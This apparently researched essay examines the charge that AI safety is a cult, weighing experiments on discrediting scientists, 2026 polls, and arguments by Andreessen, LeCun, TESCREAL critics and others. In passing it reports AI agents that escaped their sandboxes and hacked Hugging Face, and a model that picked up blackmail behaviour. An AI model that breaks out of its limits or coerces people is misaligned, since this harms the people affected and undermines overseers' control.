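| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Design flaws, faked data and conflicts of interest all lowered support, by amounts that did not differ significantly from one another. Attacks on the scientist's competence had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly expected a flaw in the evidence to matter more than a conflict of interest, and an accusation of faking the data in question to do the most damage because it discredits both the scientist and the evidence.

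A cult charge doesn't match any of these criticisms exactly, so its effect probably depends on how listeners understand it. If they take it to mean that people in AI safety are gullible and reason badly, it resembles an attack on competence, which had no effect. If they think it means the leaders deceive people, it resembles an accusation of dishonesty, which lowered belief as much as pointing out a flaw in the evidence. Based on these results, Andreessen's remark that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" should lower belief more than his remark that they belong to a cult.

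Both effects are likely to be smaller for AI. Participants had only one scientist's word for each claim and heard no reply from him. Someone forming an opinion about AI in 2026 has heard warnings from many people, including the heads of rival companies, and discrediting one of them leaves the others. The questionnaire also presented its accusations as facts. It attributed the finding of faked data to investigators from the National Science Foundation, whereas a listener may not believe an investor who calls his opponents a cult. However, the study may understate the effect of attacks on competence, since "sloppy" is a mild word and a harsher attack might have worked.

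### Labelling the claim

In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Michael Wood found no evidence that calling something a conspiracy theory makes it less believable, although people often assume it does and he had expected to confirm it. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various cover-ups and abuses of power were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Wood called them "conspiracy theories" for 67 of the participants and "ideas" for the other 83. Both groups gave the speculative claims an average of 2.46. He also included real historical conspiracies, such as the US government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. These scored slightly higher as "conspiracy theories" (3.34) than as "ideas" (3.23), but the difference was not statistically significant.

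The participants may already have made up their minds on such subjects, so Wood invented a scandal for his second experiment. He had 802 Americans read a news article in which Canada's ruling party denied using public money for its re-election campaign. The headline referred either to "conspiracy theories" or to "corruption allegations". Average belief in the allegations, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.81 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second, and the difference was again not significant. With this sample, Wood had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so the label might have a very small effect on belief but probably not a large one. In the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, the attacks that worked had effects of about 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations.

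The social psychologist Karen Douglas and her team proposed that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe, and that the label doesn't cause the disbelief. PsyPost (2022) reported their four studies. The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people* describes an experiment in which the label again made no difference to how believable people found a statement. In a second study, 199 students rated various statements, and the less they believed one, the more readily they called it a conspiracy theory. Much of the talk about an AI cult may likewise come from people who had already rejected the warnings, in which case the label's popularity is poor evidence that it persuades anyone.

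"Cult" could still be more harmful than "conspiracy theory". Wood suggests that the "conspiracy theory" label failed to reduce belief partly because films and games make conspiracies exciting. Cultists don't have that appeal. "Cult" also describes people, whereas "conspiracy theory" describes a claim. Wood thought that his label might harm the reputation of people who hold a theory even if it doesn't make the theory less believable. The article in his second experiment mentioned people who demanded an investigation. If readers thought less of those people, that did not make them believe the allegation less.

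Wood's participants also answered anonymously. He suggests people might reject a labelled claim more readily in front of peers who would judge them for accepting it. If so, calling AI safety a cult could keep people quiet about AI risk without changing their private views, and an anonymous experiment would not detect this.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Americans were worried about AI in September 2026, during a campaign of attacks on AI safety. In a *Politico* poll, 63% said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and other news reports had noted by 16 September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The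 two polls don't show a rise from 63% to 73%, because they asked different questions. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that the salience of AI, or how prominent the issue is in people's minds, rose more in one week than in the previous year. Johnston gives no figures, so the size of the rise is unclear. Higher salience also doesn't necessarily mean that more people believe AI is dangerous, since someone who thinks the danger is a hoax may think about it a great deal.

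Johnston also tracked the attacks by collecting more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identifying dozens of accounts that were promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Johnston opposes the backlash and went looking for accounts that took part in it, so his data are better evidence of when the attacks rose than of their share of the wider discussion.

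Forlini noted that sentiment against AI seemed to have grown since the Trump administration began its campaign, and asked whether the attacks might give effective altruism its biggest platform yet. It is tempting to conclude that they failed. But the effect of the attacks is the difference between two quantities:

effect = concern with the attacks − concern without them

Polls can show how much public concern changed, but not how much the attacks affected it. Suppose the share of Americans worried about AI rose from 50% at the start of September to 63% after Coxon's resignation, the warnings from company leaders and the attacks. If the resignation and warnings alone would have raised it to 70%, the attacks worked quite well, holding the figure down by 7 points. If they would have raised it to only 58%, the attacks backfired, adding 5 points.

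The attacks were also partly a response to the concern. Critics had most reason to post when the warnings were spreading fastest, so attacks and concern would have risen together even if the attacks had no effect. The *Politico* figure was in the news only eight days after the resignation, when senior officials had just joined the campaign, so many respondents had probably heard little of it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the result to mean that most Americans believed the warnings of AI industry leaders, most of whom are not effective altruists.

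Finally, these questions were about AI, not the people accused of being a cult. A voter who fears AI could count towards the 63% and still think effective altruists are a cult, and want neither them nor the companies to write the rules. The attack could therefore have discredited effective altruists without lowering the 63%.

A message test could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly divide people into three groups and give everyone the same warning about AI. One group would then read that the speaker belongs to a "doomer cult", another would read a criticism of the speaker's evidence, and the third would read nothing more. Everyone would then rate how dangerous AI is, how far they trust the speaker, and whether they support a particular bill. If the cult charge lowered trust but didn't change the other two answers, it would be harming a movement's reputation without helping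 to defeat regulation. If the test named effective altruism, researchers would also have to ask whether people had heard of it, because the name can't discredit a speaker to someone who doesn't recognise it.

### Legislators, staff and allies

Evidence about the public is a poor guide to how a legislator will act, because she acts in front of colleagues, donors and reporters. She may believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse to sponsor a bill if its best-known supporters would embarrass her. Her staff, who decide which groups get a meeting, can turn one away without changing their minds about AI, and an opinion poll would not detect either decision.

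The evidence about these people is thin and mostly anecdotal. Johnston says the backlash's arguments have gained influence with several politicians and the White House. But the administration already had economic reasons to oppose regulation, so its officials may have adopted the language because it suited them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm. He evidently wasn't deterred, but a Democrat risks little by disagreeing with Trump's officials.

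Conservatives who favour regulation would be a better test. Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could undo the agreement starting to form on AI rules, and cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. A Republican who works with them therefore risks criticism from his own side, even if nobody there thinks they are a cult. To find out whether this has happened, a researcher would have to interview staff or ask organisations that left a coalition why they did.

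Public concern may not offset that pressure. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. A legislator who drops the issue may therefore lose few voters to the other party.

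## Accelerationists and investors: "AI risk" as an apocalypse cult

Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known version of the cult charge with legislators in mind. He co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published his 7,000-word essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on its website in June 2023. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

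Andreessen first sorts the reformers by their motives, then says that motives are not enough and argues that AI can't want to kill anyone. He returns to motives only after that, when he calls the movement a cult whose beliefs should not decide the law.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrows his comparison of reformers to Baptists and bootleggers from economists. He writes that the Baptists are sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), but he thinks the bootleggers, who want rules that shut out their competitors, usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He says the big banks captured the law, and points out that they are now much larger. That doesn't show that the law made them grow, since they might have grown as much or more without it.

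He soon stretches the definition of a bootlegger, saying that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is probably one. But a think tank researcher has no competitors for a licensing law to shut out. She may exaggerate the danger to keep her grant, and it is fair to ask about that, but this is ordinary bias, which is different from an industry using a law to form a cartel. The wider definition would also cover people who earn money by spreading enthusiasm about AI, such as venture capitalists.

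Andreessen then says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and that readers should consider the arguments on their merits. He is right, and this makes his essay better than most that make the cult charge.

### The arguments on their merits

Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI a category error, meaning that it attributes to machines a property they can't have. He says that AI is mathematics and code, that evolution never prepared it to fight for survival, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". In June 2026 he still thought that common fears about technology came from misunderstanding how innovation works, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026).

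The argument answers people who expect a machine to wake up and hate its makers, but most of the case for AI risk doesn't depend on that. A smallpox virus has no wishes, and it killed a great many people. The worry is that a system that chooses actions by how well they serve an objective may choose harmful ones, including ways around its own restrictions. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in at one company is very far from the end of humanity, but it can be explained without supposing that the agents were alive. Andreessen has himself pointed to Anthropic's finding that Claude picked up blackmail from doomers' stories in its training data. If so, a machine can act as if it had a hostile aim without being alive, and comparing it to a toaster is not reassuring.

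His other argument is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are good questions, and the answers depend on which claim he means. Researchers can test whether agents sometimes break out of their limits while pursuing a task, and in July some agents did. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. Forecasts with dates can be partly tested. If humanity is still here in 2031, that will count heavily against a forecaster who put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 90%, but hardly at all against one who put it at 5%. Andreessen's complaint remains fair against warnings that don't include a date, a probability or an early sign.

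Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but replies that existing law already forbids every bad use he has heard of and that defenders can use AI too. This reply works best when there is a culprit to prosecute. In the Hugging Face case, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible. Even if he is right, legislators still have to decide what a company must do before such an incident, which is the subject of most AI safety bills.

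Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, argued against regulation without calling anyone a cultist. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) proposed that lawmakers concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning new kinds of risk that existing policy for computer systems can't handle. He recalled that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He wrote in December 2024 that the discussion of marginal risk still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. That claim is harder to make after July 2026, but his test is still usable. Applying it to the Hugging Face incident would mean asking whether ordinary computer security could have prevented it.

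### From extreme views to a cult

Andreessen asks for arguments on the merits, but then says he will question the believers' motives, which he would not normally do. He justifies this by saying that their position is "so non-scientific and so extreme" and that some of them already call for violence, an allusion to Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes on data centres. A call for violence is a good reason to oppose what it proposes, but it doesn't show why people believe in the danger, least of all people who only want independent audits.

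He then lists Californian cults, from Heaven's Gate to the Manson Family, and says it is "obvious to everyone in the Bay Area" that AI risk has become another. He thinks the believers sound extreme because they have worked themselves into a frenzy, not because they have secret knowledge. He leaves out a third possibility, that they have followed published arguments to an alarming conclusion, rightly or wrongly, even though he had just spent several paragraphs answering those arguments.

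Andreessen matches AI risk to millenarianism by quoting Wikipedia's definition and inserting his own words in square brackets. The match depends largely on these insertions. Wikipedia says that everything will change, and he adds "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world", which covers almost any important outcome. Wikipedia says believers expect a reward, and he adds that they may at least win recognition for having been right, which forecasters in general hope for. He also reverses the definition at one point. Wikipedia says that only dramatic events can change the world, but he glosses "change the world" as "prevent AI", so the campaigners he describes are trying to stop the kind of transformation that millenarians wait for. The definition better fits some people in AI safety who hope that a properly controlled superintelligence would end poverty and disease.

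Andreessen concludes that the extreme beliefs of cults should not determine the law. But in the same essay he predicts that AI will probably be the "control layer for everything in the world", and that the rules for it may matter more than anything ever has. If extreme beliefs disqualified people from advising legislators, he would be disqualified too.

### Techno-optimism under the same test

Four months later, in October 2023, Andreessen set out his own creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). His list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two accounts that promote e/acc. He defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and wanted it to keep an upward spiral of markets and machines going forever.

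Andreessen says in the manifesto that "zombie ideas" have captured his opponents, that they suffer from resentment, and that techno-optimists must help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". He doesn't use the word "cult", but he does explain why people are wrong before showing that they are, which is Bulverism again. His list of bad ideas includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", so it covers AI safety and its critics on the left.

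His method of inserting words into a definition works on his own writing too. The right-hand column below draws on the essay and the manifesto.

| Wikipedia on millenarianism | Andreessen's insertion for AI risk | A match in Andreessen's own writing |
|---|---|---|
| A transformation of society is coming | The arrival of AI | An "intelligence takeoff" |
| Only dramatic events can change the world | Bans on AI, airstrikes, nuclear strikes | Driving AI into society "as fast and hard as we possibly can" |
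| A devout group brings the change about or survives it | None | Engineers, who are "heroes, every one" |
| A disaster or battle comes first | An AI apocalypse, or its prevention | The race with China |
| A purified world follows | Bans on AI | 50 billion people, then settlements on other planets |
| Believers receive a reward | Recognition that they were right | Wealth, though for everyone |

The apocalypse-cult description fits Andreessen's own movement imperfectly, since he promises wealth to unbelievers as well and says "we are not Utopians". Meyer (2023) disputes that denial in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. But the description fits his movement about as well as it fits AI risk in his own comparison, and we learn very little about either movement from a method that classifies both as apocalypse cults.

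Many readers noticed the religious tone of Andreessen's manifesto. The political scientist Henry Farrell called it an apostolic credo and counted 113 uses of "we believe" (Farrell, 2023, *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*). An article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project called it more a religious catechism than a manifesto. Even Max Olson, a sympathetic reader, shared the text and asked whether its ideology and e/acc were "slowly moving toward religion status".

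These critics have the same problem as Andreessen, because calling a belief a creed does not show that it is false. The reposted article overstates its case in saying that the manifesto contains only assertion. Andreessen cites evidence that readers can check, such as the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of technology capture about 2% of its economic value. Farrell's objection is stronger. He says the creed assures investors that profit and progress always go together, when AI can also replace workers or put them under surveillance, depending on political choices. The complaint about untestable beliefs also applies to Andreessen's belief that more technology can solve every material problem, because he can always reply that an unsolved problem needs still more technology.

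The encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* records that Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel criticised the manifesto. A critic could cite this as a sign of a cult in the high-control sense. The block shows some impatience with criticism, but it is no evidence that anyone controls the lives of techno-optimists.

The manifesto's harshest claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder". If AI would save 8 million lives a year, a year's delay would lose 8 million lives. But if the delay also reduced the probability that AI would kill all 8 billion people alive by *d*, it would save *d* × 8 billion lives on average. The two are equal when *d* is one in a thousand. Andreessen's claim therefore holds only for someone who thinks a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk by less than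 that. His opponents think it would reduce the risk by more, and calling them murderers doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Yann LeCun and other researchers

The charge carries more authority when it comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about AI. In June 2023 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, reports that he had compared such fears to an "apocalyptic cult".

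He was unusually open about the purpose of the label. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes him describing a small number of radicals with "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and great influence on regulators. "That is why it has become necessary to oppose them," he wrote. His complaint is about political power, and it would make sense even if the radicals' reasoning were flawless.

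François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said that both doomers and people who expect AI to bring paradise had formed eschatological cults, meaning cults about the end of the world as we know it. Both, he said, included people who had stopped saving for retirement. He and LeCun were responding to screenshots from the chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group, in which members described panic and lost sleep. Such distress is a good reason to look after people, but it isn't a sign of manipulation. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) notes that staff at the British government's AI Security Institute have also sought counselling. In the screenshots, one member also reminds the others that experts "are wrong all the time", which one would not expect from a group that suppresses doubt.

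LeCun also argued to TIME that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and gave the orangutan as an example of a clever animal without one. This is a reply to people who think intelligence alone creates ambition, but not to those who expect a machine to seek money or computing power because these would help with whatever task it has. He also compared AI to the jet airliner, which engineers made safe over decades of careful work. The magazine's editors added that thousands of passengers died during that process. The comparison holds only if engineers will survive their worst mistakes with AI and learn from them, which his opponents doubt.

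In an earlier exchange on Twitter, LeCun said that until somebody had a half-credible design for such a machine, people were "discussing the sex of angels". He added that the worst outcome was that engineers would fail to make it safe and therefore not deploy it (*Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*). This is hard to reconcile with his explanation of the Hugging Face hack. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their users had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". If so, a leading company did run agents that it could not contain. LeCun could answer that these agents are nowhere near superintelligent and that the failure was preventable. But he can no longer assume that companies will hold a system back until it is safe.

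In the same October 2026 interview, he called effective altruism "super toxic" and Dario Amodei "deluded". As evidence of Amodei's ties to the movement, he pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. A brother-in-law may well influence someone's opinions, but that doesn't show the opinions are mistaken.

### What they want, and what they stand to gain

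Investors who attack AI safety say they want open competition. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the main threat to start-ups and describe American technological supremacy as a first-rank political issue. They also fear regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that restrict competition, as bootleggers did under Prohibition. Expensive compliance rules can hurt a company with ten employees more than one with ten thousand, but legislators can address this by exempting small developers.

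Andreessen also wants to beat China. In the 2023 essay he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, because he expected the Communist Party to control its population with the technology and to export it. This is also a warning of catastrophe, and it is reasonable to take it seriously. But a faster race is attractive only if the winner can control what it builds. His argument about China therefore depends on dismissing the risk of losing control of AI, which helps to explain why he attacks that fear so hard.

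Andreessen also has a great deal of money at stake. In 2026 his firm became the largest American venture capital firm by assets under management, according to AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. It had just raised $15 billion when Latent Space published *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026). He ended his 2023 essay by saying that he and his firm were thrilled to back AI engineers. The firm also helped to launch a $100 million political fund, according to Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026). In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Masnick (2026) doubts the concern for "little tech" because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

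LeCun's interests have changed. When he told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent", the company was giving its models away, which critics called reckless. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he now runs AMI Labs, which builds "world models" for industry. He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a detour on the way to real intelligence, and his company gains if customers agree.

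Pointing all this out weakens Andreessen's assurances about AI but not his arguments. It is an ad hominem argument, with the same limits as his own remark about people "paid to be doomers". Johnston surveys 18 of the firm's investments, including gambling platforms that try to get round the law and a company that runs fake social media accounts. These investments are a fair reason to doubt the firm's judgement about consumer protection, but they have no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would escape control.

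Krabbe and Walton allowed Wilma, the coal company director, to concede her interest and cite someone who doesn't share it. Andreessen can also do this, for example by citing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus mocked the manifesto in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism* for citing 56 allies and nobody who disagrees. Yet after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy. A reader who distrusts Andreessen because of his investments still has to answer that objection. Marcus also objected to the attacks on Coxon's character, and accepted that Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, though not to everything he had said about the future.

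## AI ethics critics: the cult charge as a claim about distraction and resources

Marc Andreessen calls AI safety a cult, but some AI ethics critics put him in the same movement as the people he attacks. These critics think that those who fear superintelligence and those racing to build it share a faith that it will arrive, and that this faith draws attention, money and political effort away from people whom AI already harms. Investors usually make the cult charge to prevent regulation, whereas AI ethics critics want more regulation of things like biased hiring software and deepfakes, and don't want AI companies or their allies to write it.

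### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

The main scholarly source for this view is a paper that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres once belonged to the movement and now calls effective altruism a cult. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Their answer is a "bundle" of seven ideologies with the acronym TESCREAL. Two of them are rationalism and effective altruism. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay, defines the other five roughly as follows:

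- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Longtermism: effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

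Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sets out the history they give. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent member of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word in 1957. Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper dates the movement to the late 1980s.

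The paper also claims that the seven ideologies share members, promise both paradise and apocalypse, and keep the old eugenicists' prejudices, especially their preoccupation with IQ. It lists Andreessen, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among the wealthy supporters. Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI serves eugenic ideals. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, adds that the race harms marginalised groups and centralises power, and that the people running it use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

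Shared intellectual origins are poor evidence of shared aims. Galton also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to find racial bias in software. Gebru and Torres have better evidence in recent statements by leading figures, including their support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence Jaiswal calls scientific racism. Such statements are a fair reason to distrust those figures on discrimination. But the paper calls these attitudes "pervasive", and a collection of quotations can't show how common they are among thousands of people.

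Their best argument doesn't depend on history. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, engineers can test a system with a specific application but can't properly test an undefined one like AGI. A hospital can check how well a program reads X-rays, but nobody can list the tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. People in AI safety make much the same complaint about the leading companies, so this is an odd reason to call AI safety a cult.

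Other scholars have used the history more aggressively. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records that some ethics researchers thought these ideologies undermined the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on aligning AI with human values. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, says that the threat of apocalypse has driven members of the bundle to try to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. That describes Anthropic's founders fairly well, but not Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop.

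### Brennan's reply

Brennan agrees that the concept identifies something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. Someone new to Silicon Valley may need its unspoken assumptions pointed out.

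Brennan objects that Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist can fear AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres accept in their paper that not everyone who pursues AGI subscribes to them. But in a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres calls the bundle a "movement", which suggests more common purpose than overlapping membership can establish.

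Andreessen opposes most AI regulation, while people in networks that Moskovitz and Tallinn fund often campaign for it. Knowing that all three men appear on the same list would not help a legislator predict how they would react to a bill. DAIR's page quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Even if they do, the two groups disagree about what Congress should do now.

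Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, while those who don't expect this worry about climate change. Arithmetic partly supports this. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million deaths on average, which would justify an enormous effort even if nobody cared about future generations. If the chance is one in a billion, the average is eight deaths, and only the trillions of people who might live later could make the risk a leading priority. The case for prioritizing AI risk therefore depends heavily on longtermism only if extinction is very unlikely, and Brennan says that people who worry about AI don't think it is.

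Brennan, a member of the effective altruist community, mostly answers Torres's essays, not the paper Torres wrote with Gebru. Brennan ends by attributing Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, so the description has some basis, but it doesn't answer Gebru's argument about testing. It also explains a person's opinion by their wider beliefs, much as the TESCREAL paper does.

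### Believers in power

Nathalie Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University, published the current version of the charge nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), her article about "the cult of AI", describes believers who expect to build all-knowing machines, upload their own minds and eventually replace the human species. She used to think such people were not worth debating, but changed her mind in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power". In her view, their ultimate aim is to automate away human labour and autonomy and to replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. Like others, she calls this worldview technofascism.

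Her main example is Musk, whose company SpaceX attracts investors partly by promising AGI. She describes his spending on elections and his part in destroying American aid programmes. These would be just as serious if he had no opinion about machine consciousness, and a belief that minds can be uploaded doesn't show that someone wants to abolish democracy. A company could also advertise AGI for reasons that have nothing to do with a cult. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of AGI as a central part of the industry's sales pitch to investors, and a pitch can work whether or not the person making it is sincere.

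Maréchal's "cult" consists mainly of people who build AI. AI safety comes into it through TESCREAL, which includes rationalism and effective altruism. But she says that believers are "so excited about this grim future" that they will go to extraordinary lengths to reach it, whereas people campaigning to ban superintelligence want to prevent it. A policymaker who relied on the article to understand AI safety would misjudge many of the people who ask to meet about it.

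She was happy to replace the acronym TESCREAL, which some colleagues found off-putting, with other names, such as the writer Adam Becker's "ideology of technological salvation". "Cult" has connotations that Becker's phrase lacks. In November 2026 she discussed her article on *Let's Talk About Sects*, a podcast about cults. The page for the episode, "Engineering Dystopia", directs people harmed by cults to organisations that can help them. Listeners could easily assume that she was describing a high-control group. Her complaint is that these people have too much power over everyone else, not that a leader has too much power over them.

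Philip Ball blames the industry more directly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in *Prospect*. He argues that AI companies have imposed the extinction story on the public by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks they now "seem to believe this myth themselves". Ball was dismayed that journalists reported the fears of Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger without asking where those fears came from. His complaint is fair, because skill at building AI models doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of humanity.

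But Ball's own examples count against the word "imposed". He mentions Stephen Hawking; Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014; Yudkowsky, whose institute wants the companies to stop; and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely. AI companies have spread the story and may profit from it, but they did not invent it. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, goes further than Ball and says that the industry's warnings conceal reactionary political aims. Even if an executive has such aims, they would not explain why Hinton gives the same warning.

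### The distraction argument

The practical complaint behind all this is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the complaint, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument runs:

1. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of them.
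3. They would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. So people and governments do less about present harms than they would have done.

Critics often leave out the third step, which is the hardest to support. A foundation that stops funding AI safety might start funding research on biased software, but it might also fund malaria nets or museums.

"Distraction" also implies that the danger does not deserve the attention. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that gives nearly all its drone safety money to bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The engineers who worry about drones hitting passenger jets lose their jobs. The satire works because nobody believes the dogs are a real danger. If there were a one in ten chance that the dogs would kill everyone, the country would be right to fund the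 bloggers, though it should still work to keep drones away from jets.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues assessed a more elaborate version of the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and found it largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they had an interest in that conclusion. They also note that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved everyone's full attention. A company can use present harms in this way to avoid rules on its future products, if it can use future dangers to avoid rules on the products it has now.

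### Attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various risks, how likely those risks were, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included every question.

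The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
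|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because testing dozens of hypotheses will turn up some differences by chance. Only one of the seven changes was a decrease. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the decrease didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

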